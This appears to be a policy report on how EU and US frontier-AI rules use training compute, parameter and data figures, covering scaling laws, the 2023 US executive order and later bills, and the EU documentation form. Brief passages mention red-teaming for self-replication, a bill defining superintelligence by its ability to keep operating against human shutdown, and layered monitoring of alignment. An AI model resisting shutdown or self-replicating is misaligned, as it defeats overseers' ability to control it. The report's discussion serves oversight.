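# Compute, parameter and data fields in EU and US rules for frontier AI models

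## How compute, parameters and data relate to what a model can do

Several laws and draft rules in the European Union and the United States apply only to the largest artificial intelligence models. They include the rescinded US executive order of 2023, the EU's AI Act, and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Their drafters have mostly measured "largest" by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Some of the rules also require developers to record a model's size and the data used to train it.

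A regulator can use declared compute, parameter and data figures in two ways. In threshold triggering, it compares a figure with a fixed limit only to decide whether a legal duty applies. In capability prediction, it uses the figures to estimate how a model will perform, before or without testing it. Prediction needs far more information, and a rule that works well as a trigger may provide almost nothing useful for prediction.

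### What the figures measure

A large language model computes the probability of each possible next token in a text. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. The model calculates these probabilities through many multiplications and additions, using learned numbers called parameters. During training, software compares the probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely.

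Pre-training is the large first run, usually on trillions of tokens of general text. Post-training is all later training, including fine-tuning on selected examples, such as good answers to questions, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and is trained to favor those that score well. Cumulative training compute is the total compute used in the stages that a given rule counts, and rules differ in what they count.

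Compute is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), which is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the speed of a chip. Meta trained its model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Each chip has a peak speed close to 10^15 FLOP per second. At that speed, a single chip would need more than 300 years to perform 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model (one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks) carries systemic risk if it was trained with more than that amount of compute.

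A model's size can be measured by its total parameters or by its active parameters, which are those used to process any one token. The two counts are the same for a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, so its active parameters are a fraction of its total parameters.

### Where the factor of six comes from

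For a dense model built on the transformer, the standard design for language models, a short formula gives the approximate training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute is about 6PD operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed in training, including repeats. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) explained the factor of 6 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, bringing the total to about 6 operations per parameter per token.

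The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold.

The formula omits the work of relating each token to the others in the model's input, which grows with the length of the input. The omission hardly matters for Llama 3.1 405B, for which Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the short formula with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count. Kaplan and colleagues could neglect this work because the width of their models (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token internally) was far greater than a twelfth of the input length. A footnote in the Commission's guidelines restates this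 condition with the number of parameters in place of the width, which looks like a mistake. Nearly every language model has billions more parameters than a twelfth of its input length, so even a model trained mostly on very long inputs would meet the footnote's condition, although the short formula fails for such a model.

Mixture-of-experts models can cause a bigger error if P is the total parameter count instead of the active count. A hypothetical model with 1 trillion total parameters, 50 billion of them active, and 10 trillion training tokens would need 3 × 10^24 FLOP based on the active count, which is below the EU threshold. Using the total count would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold. Developers can check such figures against their hardware records by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed per chip and the share of that peak achieved. The two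 methods typically agree to within a factor of two.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error or score to its compute, parameters and data. The usual measure of error is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. A lower loss means better predictions. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as models grow, by about 5% for each doubling of parameters if data and compute are ample.

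The best-known formula dates from two years later. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final losses with

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters (P in the compute formula) and D again the number of tokens. E is the loss that an ideal model would still have, because nobody can be certain of the next word in ordinary text. A/N^a is a penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^b a penalty for training on a finite amount of text. The exponents a and b set how fast the penalties shrink. At values around 0.35, a tenfold increase in parameters cuts the size penalty to a little under half.

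The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original figures and refitted the formula.

| | E | A | B | a | b | Implied best ratio of tokens to parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit, 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 | about 70 |
| Corrected fit, 2024 | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 2085.43 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | about 20 |

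The original team confirmed that the program that searched for their constants had stopped too early. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 in print also raised the data penalty by about 13% for a dataset of 10^11 tokens. The corrected constants are still imprecise, with a standard error of 1,293 on B. Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 advice still holds because they had also reached it by two other methods. They advised developers who want the lowest loss from a fixed amount of compute to increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

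Hoffmann and colleagues tested that advice by comparing two models with roughly the same training compute. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. In the corrected formula, Chinchilla's size penalty is 0.0815 and its data penalty is 0.0752, while Gopher's are 0.0503 and 0.1321. Adding E gives a predicted loss of 1.974 for Chinchilla and 2.000 for Gopher. In tests, Chinchilla had lower loss than Gopher on every part of a large collection of texts, a difference that a regulator could not have predicted from training compute alone.

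Ranking models by compute alone can put them in the wrong order. Developers now often train far past 20 tokens per parameter because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, that ratio is optimal only for training cost, and a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 tokens per parameter. It took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 7.5 × 10^22 for the 3.8-billion-parameter model, yet its loss under the corrected formula is worse, at about 2.27 against 2.10. Both values are only illustrative, because a ratio of 60,000 is far outside the range used to fit the formula.

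A scaling law is a curve fitted to experimental results, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says it is still unclear why loss follows that curve. The constants depend on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens. They changed when *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the formula on a different dataset. The recommended amount of data also depends on the model's design. For language models that generate text by diffusion rather than by predicting one token after another, *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) recommends 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as the Chinchilla rule.

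*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that the Chinchilla formula becomes less accurate as the gap in compute grows between the runs used to fit it and the run being predicted. Even a run with 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, about the top of both ranges in the 2022 study, would have used only about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1/200 of the EU threshold. Newer formulas, such as the one in *Skaling* (2026), have smaller errors in most of the published comparisons, but they also need a set of similar models to start from.

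### From loss to capability

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and most of the tokens have little to do with the skills that would worry a regulator. Gopher and Chinchilla differ only slightly in loss. Gopher's loss of 2.000 corresponds to a typical probability of 13.5% for the correct next token, and Chinchilla's 1.974 to 13.9%. Yet their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, differ by more than seven percentage points. The size of that difference can't be calculated from the loss formula alone and has to be measured on models whose losses and scores are known.

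Chinchilla scored below Gopher in four of the 57 subjects: college mathematics (32% against 37%), econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. Both models did poorly in these subjects, where each question has four options and guessing would score about 25%, so part of the reversal may be chance. Still, it fits the evidence Erben and colleagues review, in which compute tracks average performance across many tasks but does not reliably predict performance on any single task.

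Post-training makes compute, parameters and data even less reliable guides to what a model can do. The loss formula describes only pre-training, and a little well-chosen training afterwards can change a test score substantially. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters that rose from 45% to 68% on a standard test of mathematical reasoning after extra training that used about 2% of its original compute. The share of compute that goes into post-training has also grown in some models. Erben and colleagues put fine-tuning on example answers at about 1% of pre-training compute for Llama 3.1 405B, and post-training at roughly 20% of the total for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from post-training techniques, among which it includes letting a model use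 more computing power while it generates an answer. Counts of training compute exclude that computing power. The report adds that more compute for initial training still helps.

### What each use requires

Threshold triggering only requires the regulator to compare one number, C, with a limit, so a moderate error in C changes the outcome only for models close to the limit. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, is above 10^25 FLOP whether the true figure is 3.8 × 10^25 or 4.06 × 10^25. C does not have to measure what a model can do, as long as models above the limit deserve a closer look more often than models below it. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* quotes the Commission's description of training compute as an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Compute has two practical advantages over better proxies. A developer can estimate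 it before training starts, and an outsider can check it roughly against what is known about the developer's hardware.

To predict a model's capabilities, the regulator needs the inputs to a scaling law, including at least the parameter and token counts as separate figures. It also needs a curve fitted on models with similar designs, data and post-training, and a known relationship between loss or compute and scores on the tests that matter. A declaration form can supply the inputs for one model, but the curve and the relationship to test scores have to come from many models whose inputs and test results are both known.

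Whether a rule can serve either use therefore depends on its answers to these questions:

- Which fields exist? Training compute is enough for a trigger. Prediction calls for parameters and tokens too, and for a mixture-of-experts model both the total and the active count.
- How precisely must developers report them? Suppose a form records only that a model with 70 billion parameters saw between 1 and 10 trillion tokens. In the corrected formula its predicted loss could then lie anywhere in a range of 0.048, nearly twice the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla.
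- Which training stages do they cover? A figure for pre-training alone misses the stage from which many recent gains have come, and a single total hides how the developer divided the compute.
- When are they due? Before training, the numbers are plans. After release, a prediction has lost most of its value, because anyone with access can test the model.
- Who sees them? Fitting a curve takes figures from several developers in one place, so a regulator who receives them all can attempt it, and outside researchers can do so only if the figures are public.
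- Do test results come with them? Without scores from the same models, the regulator has nothing with which to turn a predicted loss into an expected performance.

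## The 2023 US executive order and the reporting rule drafted under it

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing the most powerful AI models and from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster (Federal Register, 2023). A computing cluster is a set of machines networked so that they can work on one task.

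### What section 4.2 required

Model developers had to give the government information on three subjects:

- their current and planned training activities, including how they protected the training process from physical and cyber attack
- who owned and who held the model's weights (its parameters), and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response

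The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, developers had to report the results of any tests they had run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, discovery and exploitation of software flaws, use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had not tested its model for one of these dangers had no result to report for it.

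Cluster owners had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. Computing power was the only quantity that section 4.2 required anyone to report.

The order called the models in question "dual-use foundation models". Its definition covers models trained on broad data, usable in many contexts and containing "at least tens of billions of parameters", which perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or which someone could easily modify to do so. A developer can hardly check the condition about dangerous tasks before the model exists. The order told the Commerce Department to define technical conditions for reporting and set numerical limits for the meantime:

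- more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations for models in general
- more than 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA
- a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for clusters in a single data center with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second

The general limit is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and Llama 3.1 405B falls between the two. The biological limit is a thousand times lower than the general one, so it covers much smaller models. Even the Commission's example model with 600 million parameters would have exceeded it if trained mostly on biological sequences.

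A cluster would need about 100,000 H100 chips to reach the cluster limit, roughly six times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Running at 40% of its peak, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. Meta's cluster would take about six months at the same efficiency. A developer could therefore train a reportable model on a cluster below the limit.

Neither section 4.2 nor the rule that the Commerce Department later proposed shows how the 10^26 threshold was derived. In September 2024, the department wrote that the figure "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". The order thus applied to models that companies were expected to build next and to almost no existing ones. California's legislature later used the same number in its frontier transparency law.

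Section 4.2 also directed the department to propose rules for American cloud companies that rent computing power to foreign customers. A provider would have had to report when a foreign person used its service to train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report had to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run, but it did not have to state how much compute the run had used. The interim test again combined 10^26 operations with a cluster limit.

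### The legal basis and the January 2024 survey

The reporting duties for developers and cluster owners rested on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president powers to ensure that American industry can supply the national defense. One is the power to require reports and records from companies, including for studies of what the country's industry can produce. Executive Order 13603 had earlier passed this power to the Commerce Department, which gave it to its Bureau of Industry and Security, the office that also administers export controls.

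To use the Act, the bureau had to connect AI models with defense supply. In the proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024, the bureau argued that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need the most capable models to stay competitive. The government therefore had to know, it said, how many companies were building such models, what characteristics the models had, and whether they were reliable and secure. In its view, the government also had to prepare for adversaries who might use similar models to develop weapons. This reasoning could justify questions about almost any property of a model, including its size and training data.

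The bureau collected the first round of information through a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. It surveyed companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The proposed rule does not reproduce the questions. The bureau wrote only that the survey gathered the information called for in section 4.2(a), and that most of its industry surveys cover subjects such as employment, supply chains, finances, and research and development, sometimes with a few industry-specific questions, so it is unclear whether the companies had to give exact figures for compute, parameters or tokens. The bureau treats the answers as confidential business information, which the Act forbids it to publish unless the president determines that withholding them would harm the national defense.

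### How the proposed rule would have worked

The proposed rule would have made the one-off survey a regular procedure. It covered US citizens, permanent residents and organizations, and anyone located in the United States.

1. Every quarter, on 15 January, April, July and October, a covered company would email the bureau if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned one within six months. The same applied to acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster above the limit. A notice due on 15 April would include everything planned up to 15 October.
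2. The bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer them all.
3. If an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it. If the bureau needed clarification, the company would have seven days to respond, with the option of requesting an extension.
4. A company with nothing new to report would confirm this each quarter. After seven such confirmations in a row it could stop until it had a reportable activity again.

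Each notice covered the next six months, so the bureau would usually have learned of a large run before it began. But a company that decided on a run in late April and started it in May could have waited until the July notice to report it.

The questions had to address the three topics listed in section 4.2(a)(i) of the executive order: training activities and their protection, ownership and protection of weights, and red-team results. They also had to address a fourth topic, which was other information about the safety and reliability of the models, or about activities or risks that raise national security concerns. The bureau presented all four topics as requirements of section 4.2(a)(i), although the fourth does not appear there. Adding it gave the bureau more freedom to ask questions than the order's list did.

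#### Which operations count

The rule's definition of training covered any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including pre-training techniques and fine-tuning techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the developer trains a model toward answers that people prefer. Post-training therefore counted as training, but the text did not settle whether a developer had to add the stages together. For example, a company might use 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. It would have to notify the bureau if the stages counted as one run, because the total of 1.2 × 10^26 is over the limit, but not if they counted as two, because each is under it.

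The rule was clearer about the unit, with a note specifying that each multiply-accumulate step (D = A × B + C) counts as two operations, as it does in the formula C ≈ 6PD. Without the note, a company could have counted each step as one operation and reported a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations as 7.5 × 10^25, which is under the limit.

The bureau proposed three changes to the order's interim conditions for clusters. It raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would exclude some clusters. It dropped the condition that all machines be in a single data center, which could bring in others. It also specified that the theoretical maximum should be calculated "without sparsity", meaning without the higher speed that some chips reach by skipping multiplications by zero. The proposal did not specify the numerical precision. Chips perform more operations per second on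 shorter numbers, so the same cluster could be above or below 10^20 depending on which of the manufacturer's figures its owner used.

The rule left out the lower limit for biological models. The bureau planned to cover those in a separate survey.

#### The expected burden

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the limits for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. Split equally among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or a little over eight weeks of one employee's time. This is little staff time for a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations.

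The bureau accepted comments until 11 October 2024 and was particularly interested in views on the quarterly schedule, the thresholds, and how to collect and store information it called "extremely sensitive". The schedule was a compromise between giving the government up-to-date information and giving companies a predictable workload. More frequent notices would have covered runs planned at short notice, but would have required more paperwork about plans that might still change.

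### What the reports would have left out

The proposed rule used compute to decide who had to report, but it had no field for the exact amount. The table compares the facts that matter for predicting capability with what the two texts required.

| Fact | Executive Order 14110 | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A limit that decides who reports | A limit that decides who reports |
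| Number of parameters | "Tens of billions", only in a definition | "Tens of billions", only in a definition |
| Number of training tokens | No mention | No mention |
| Computing power of a cluster | Owners must report the amount | A limit that decides who reports; not among the four topics |
| Red-team results | Developers must report them | Developers must report them |

Training a dense model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, as does training one with 200 billion parameters on 100 trillion tokens. The quarterly notice could be identical for both, and for a run that used ten times as many operations, because the company only had to identify an activity above the limit.

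The phrase "tens of billions of parameters" would have helped little, because it sets no exact minimum and does not distinguish total from active parameters. The duty to send a notice did not depend on the phrase either, since the rule's operative text required a notice for any AI training run above 10^26 operations. The definition mattered only for the questions that followed the notice.

A regulator could have made a rough estimate of training compute from cluster data. A cluster with a peak of 2 × 10^20 operations per second, running for 90 days at 40% of that peak, performs about 6 × 10^26 operations. But the regulator would need to know the running time, the efficiency and how much of the cluster the developer had used for other work, and the rule required none of these figures.

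The bureau could have asked for all of these fields, including parameter and token counts, which would fit easily under training activities. Its questions had to address the four topics but "may not be limited to" them. But the text did not require the bureau to ask for these fields, or to ask every company in the same way. The bureau would have sent its instructions on format only after receiving a company's notice. If one developer gave total parameters and another active parameters, or one counted repeated tokens and another did not, the answers would have been hard to compare.

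Red-team results were the most informative part of the package because they describe what a model can do. They would have given the bureau some of the test results needed to predict capabilities, but not the compute, parameter and token figures to relate them to. Companies also choose different tests and put different amounts of effort into them, so a failure to find a dangerous ability in one model cannot be compared directly with a success in another. Because the answers were confidential, outside researchers could not have used them to fit a scaling law.

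### Rescission

President Donald Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This removed the instruction to collect reports but did not by itself remove the power to collect them, which came from the Defense Production Act and the earlier delegation.

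The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, appears never to have become final. A February 2026 copy of an independent tracker of federal rules shows no matching final rule, but this is weak evidence because the tracker matches rules automatically and had not fully processed the document. The proposal also cited the rescinded order as part of its authority, so a final version would have needed a new justification.

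### The federal position in December 2026

The federal government now relies mainly on voluntary cooperation. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs agencies to set up a framework for reviewing "covered frontier models" before their release. The Federal Register text provides for developers to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as critical infrastructure operators. An earlier draft reportedly set a window of up to 90 days. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) recounts that Trump withdrew that draft on 21 May after reportedly raising concerns that it would hinder American companies competing with Chinese models.

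The order directs agencies to develop a classified set of tests of cyber capabilities and to use those tests, rather than a compute limit, to decide which models are covered. The definition is due by 1 August 2026. Officials who can test a model directly have less need to predict its abilities from its compute, parameters and data. But the process can begin only once a model exists and its developer is willing to share it. The Congressional Research Service warns that major developers may decline to take part, that the criteria may be too narrow, or that the review may be too short to find the risks. It also expects that participants may face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and red-team results, although the order contains no standard form for the answers.

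Cooperation has not been entirely voluntary in practice. According to the same briefing, the administration required Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as intended) during training and deployment. An internal team checks that these controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent board committee oversees the process. None of these layers involves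 reporting compute, parameters or data to the government. The accord does not specify an auditor or testing method, so results from different companies may not be comparable.

#### A possible federal law

Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law when Keith (2026) reported on the debate on 2 December in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The bill closest in subject to the 2023 order is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

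The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) returns to the limit of 10^26 operations. It also settles the question that the 2024 rule left open, by counting any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification together with the original training run. The model in the earlier example, with 8 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, would clearly be covered. The bill would let a new official in the Commerce Department raise the limit but not lower it, even if smaller models became dangerous.

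The heaviest duties would depend on a developer's revenue and AI spending as well as compute. To count as "large", a developer would also need to have more than $50 million in revenue and to have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and undergo yearly audits, and very large ones would also need continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization.

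The bill would require all frontier developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the report's contents as the model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. It lists no figures for compute, parameters or tokens, so judging by the summary, the bill would again use compute as a trigger without requiring developers to publish it.

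Other proposals use capabilities as the trigger. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes one such bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill defines superintelligence by criteria such as the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorization and keep operating when a human tries to shut it down.

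#### Pre-emption of state laws

The original FRONTIER Act would pre-empt state law by barring states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. Supporters of a single federal rule argue that companies operating nationwide would otherwise face conflicting definitions and duties. In the debate Keith covered, Utah state legislator Doug Fiefia objected that even a three-year bar on state rules would be too long for such a fast-changing technology.

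The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considers onerous. In March 2026, the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), which also reports the vote and the order.

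The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, followed in July 2026 with a draft policy statement. The draft treats state laws such as Colorado's AI Act as pre-empted where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. None of these federal measures is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to pre-empt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

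After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

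## The EU's documentation form for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to record several figures that the US reporting rule of 2024 had no field for, including a model's parameter count and the amount of data used to train it. A provider is usually the company that developed the model. The requirement applies to models on the EU market, including those below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

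### The duty in Article 53

The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists four duties. Providers must:

- document how they trained and tested the model and what its evaluation found, and supply this record to the authorities on request
- give information to downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own AI systems
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
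- publish a summary of the content used for training

The authorities are the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, and the national bodies that enforce the Act in each member state.

Two annexes set the minimum contents of the documentation. Annex XI covers what the authorities may request. As summarized in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it includes the architecture and number of parameters, the design of the training process, the data, the computational resources, and the known or estimated energy consumption. A further part of Annex XI applies only to models with systemic risk. Annex XII covers the information for downstream providers. The list on the European Commission's *Annex XII* page also includes the number of parameters and the type and origin of the data, but not training compute or the amount of data.

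Article 53 also lets the Commission change these requirements through delegated acts, which are binding rules that supplement or amend parts of a law. The Commission can use them to set a common method for measuring compute and energy, and to amend both annexes as the technology develops. It could therefore add a field such as active parameters without new legislation.

#### The open-source exemption

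Providers of open-source models do not have to draw up the documentation for authorities or for downstream providers. To qualify for this exemption, they must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets others access, use, modify and distribute it. They must also publish its parameters and information on its architecture and use.

The exemption does not cover the copyright policy or the public summary of training content, and it does not apply to models with systemic risk. An open model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP therefore normally needs full documentation.

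Below that threshold, a developer can release an open model without recording its training compute or token count for anyone. Outsiders can count the parameters in the published weights, but they can't tell from the weights how many tokens the developer trained on.

### The Code of Practice

Providers can show compliance with Article 53 by following an approved code of practice until the EU publishes a harmonised standard (a technical standard that gives companies that follow it a legal presumption of compliance). The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was finished on 10 July 2025, according to AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025). The news site The Decoder reports that thirteen independent experts developed it with comments from more than 1,000 interested parties.

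A provider that does not sign the voluntary Code still has to produce the documentation that Article 53 requires, and must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. It does not have to follow the Code's format or levels of precision, which the Act does not set.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* requires signatories to record all the information listed in the Model Documentation Form by the time they place a model on the market. They can fill in the Form or use another format. They must update the record when the model changes and keep earlier versions until ten years after the model reached the market. Nuria Oliver was co-chair and Rishi Bommasani vice-chair of the working group responsible for the chapter.

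A company that fine-tunes someone else's model may become the provider of the modified version. It then documents only its own modification and names the model it started from. An authority would also need the original developer's documentation to find the total compute and data used to train the modified model.

### The quantitative fields

Boxes next to each entry in the *Model Documentation Form* show whether the information is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. The three often receive the same fact at different levels of precision.

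The table shows what each would learn about a hypothetical dense model with 280 billion parameters. Its developer trains it on 14 trillion tokens, using each token once, on 10,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed. Training takes about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, by the formula C ≈ 6PD, and lasts about 68 days. The energy figure assumes that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling.

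| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 2.8 × 10^11 (two significant figures) | 100–500 billion (one of eight ranges) | 100–500 billion (one of eight ranges) |
| Size of training data | 1.4 × 10^13 tokens (two significant figures) | 1 × 10^13 tokens (one significant figure) | Nothing |
| Training compute | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP (two significant figures) | 10^25 FLOP (order of magnitude) | Nothing |
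| Training time | 7 × 10^1 days; 7 × 10^5 H100 days (one significant figure each) | 1–3 months (one of four ranges) | Nothing |
| Energy used for training | 2.3 × 10^4 MWh (two significant figures) | 2.3 × 10^4 MWh (two significant figures) | Nothing |
| Compute to generate 100,000 tokens | 5.6 × 10^16 FLOP (two significant figures) | 5.6 × 10^16 FLOP (two significant figures) | Nothing |

The numbers of significant figures are minimums, so a provider may give more detail.

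#### Parameters

The boundaries between the eight parameter ranges are at 500 million, 5 billion, 15 billion, 50 billion, 100 billion, 500 billion and 1 trillion. Gopher and Llama 3.1 405B would both fall in the range from 100 to 500 billion. The highest range has no upper limit, so a national authority could not distinguish a model with 2 trillion parameters from one with 10 trillion.

#### Data

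Providers give separate figures for training, testing and validation data. (Developers use validation data to compare versions of a model during development.) Providers choose the unit and have to define it. The Form suggests tokens or documents for text, and hours or frames for video. Document counts are of little use in a scaling law because a document can be a short comment or a whole book.

Rounding to one significant figure can cause an error of up to a third. For example, if the entry is 1 × 10^13 tokens, the actual count could be anywhere from 9.5 to 15 trillion. With two significant figures, the error is at most about 5%.

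#### Training compute

Providers may measure or estimate training compute, and must describe the method they used unless a delegated act has set one. The choice of method can matter more to the AI Office than the rounding, because estimates based on the model's size and on the training hardware can differ by up to a factor of two. The Form does not specify which stages of training to include in the total, but the Commission's guidelines address this.

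National authorities see only the order of magnitude. The Form gives 10^24 as an example but does not define the term. For a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a provider could keep the power of ten and report 10^24, or round to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale and report 10^25, which would make the model look as if it had reached the systemic-risk threshold. A national authority would need to know which convention the provider used.

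#### Training time

The provider reports training time to the AI Office in wall-clock days, the time from start to finish, and in hardware days, the total days worked by all the chips. It lists hardware days separately for each type of chip. Dividing hardware days by wall-clock days gives the average number of chips in use. In the hypothetical case, 7 × 10^5 hardware days over 70 wall-clock days gives an average of 10,000 chips.

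The AI Office can also use these entries to check the declared compute. At peak speed, 7 × 10^5 H100 days would provide about 6 × 10^25 operations, so a declared 2.4 × 10^25 implies that the chips ran at 40% of peak. An implied figure above 100% would show that an entry was wrong or that the entries covered different stages. The provider must describe the period it measured, but the Form does not require that period to match the one covered by the compute figure.

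#### How much the rounding matters

The corrected Chinchilla formula can be used to estimate how much information each recipient loses. For the hypothetical model, the rounded parameter and token counts given to the AI Office narrow the predicted loss to a range 0.0015 wide. The entries given to a national authority leave a range 0.037 wide, which is larger than the gap of 0.026 between Gopher and Chinchilla. Nearly all of the extra uncertainty comes from the broad parameter ranges. The calculation covers only rounding and assumes that the formula fits the model, which it may not.

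### Energy and inference compute

Energy and inference compute are the only quantities for which national authorities receive figures as precise as those the AI Office receives. Providers can enter "N/A" for training energy if they cannot estimate it because a cloud or hardware supplier has not given them essential information. They should then state what is missing.

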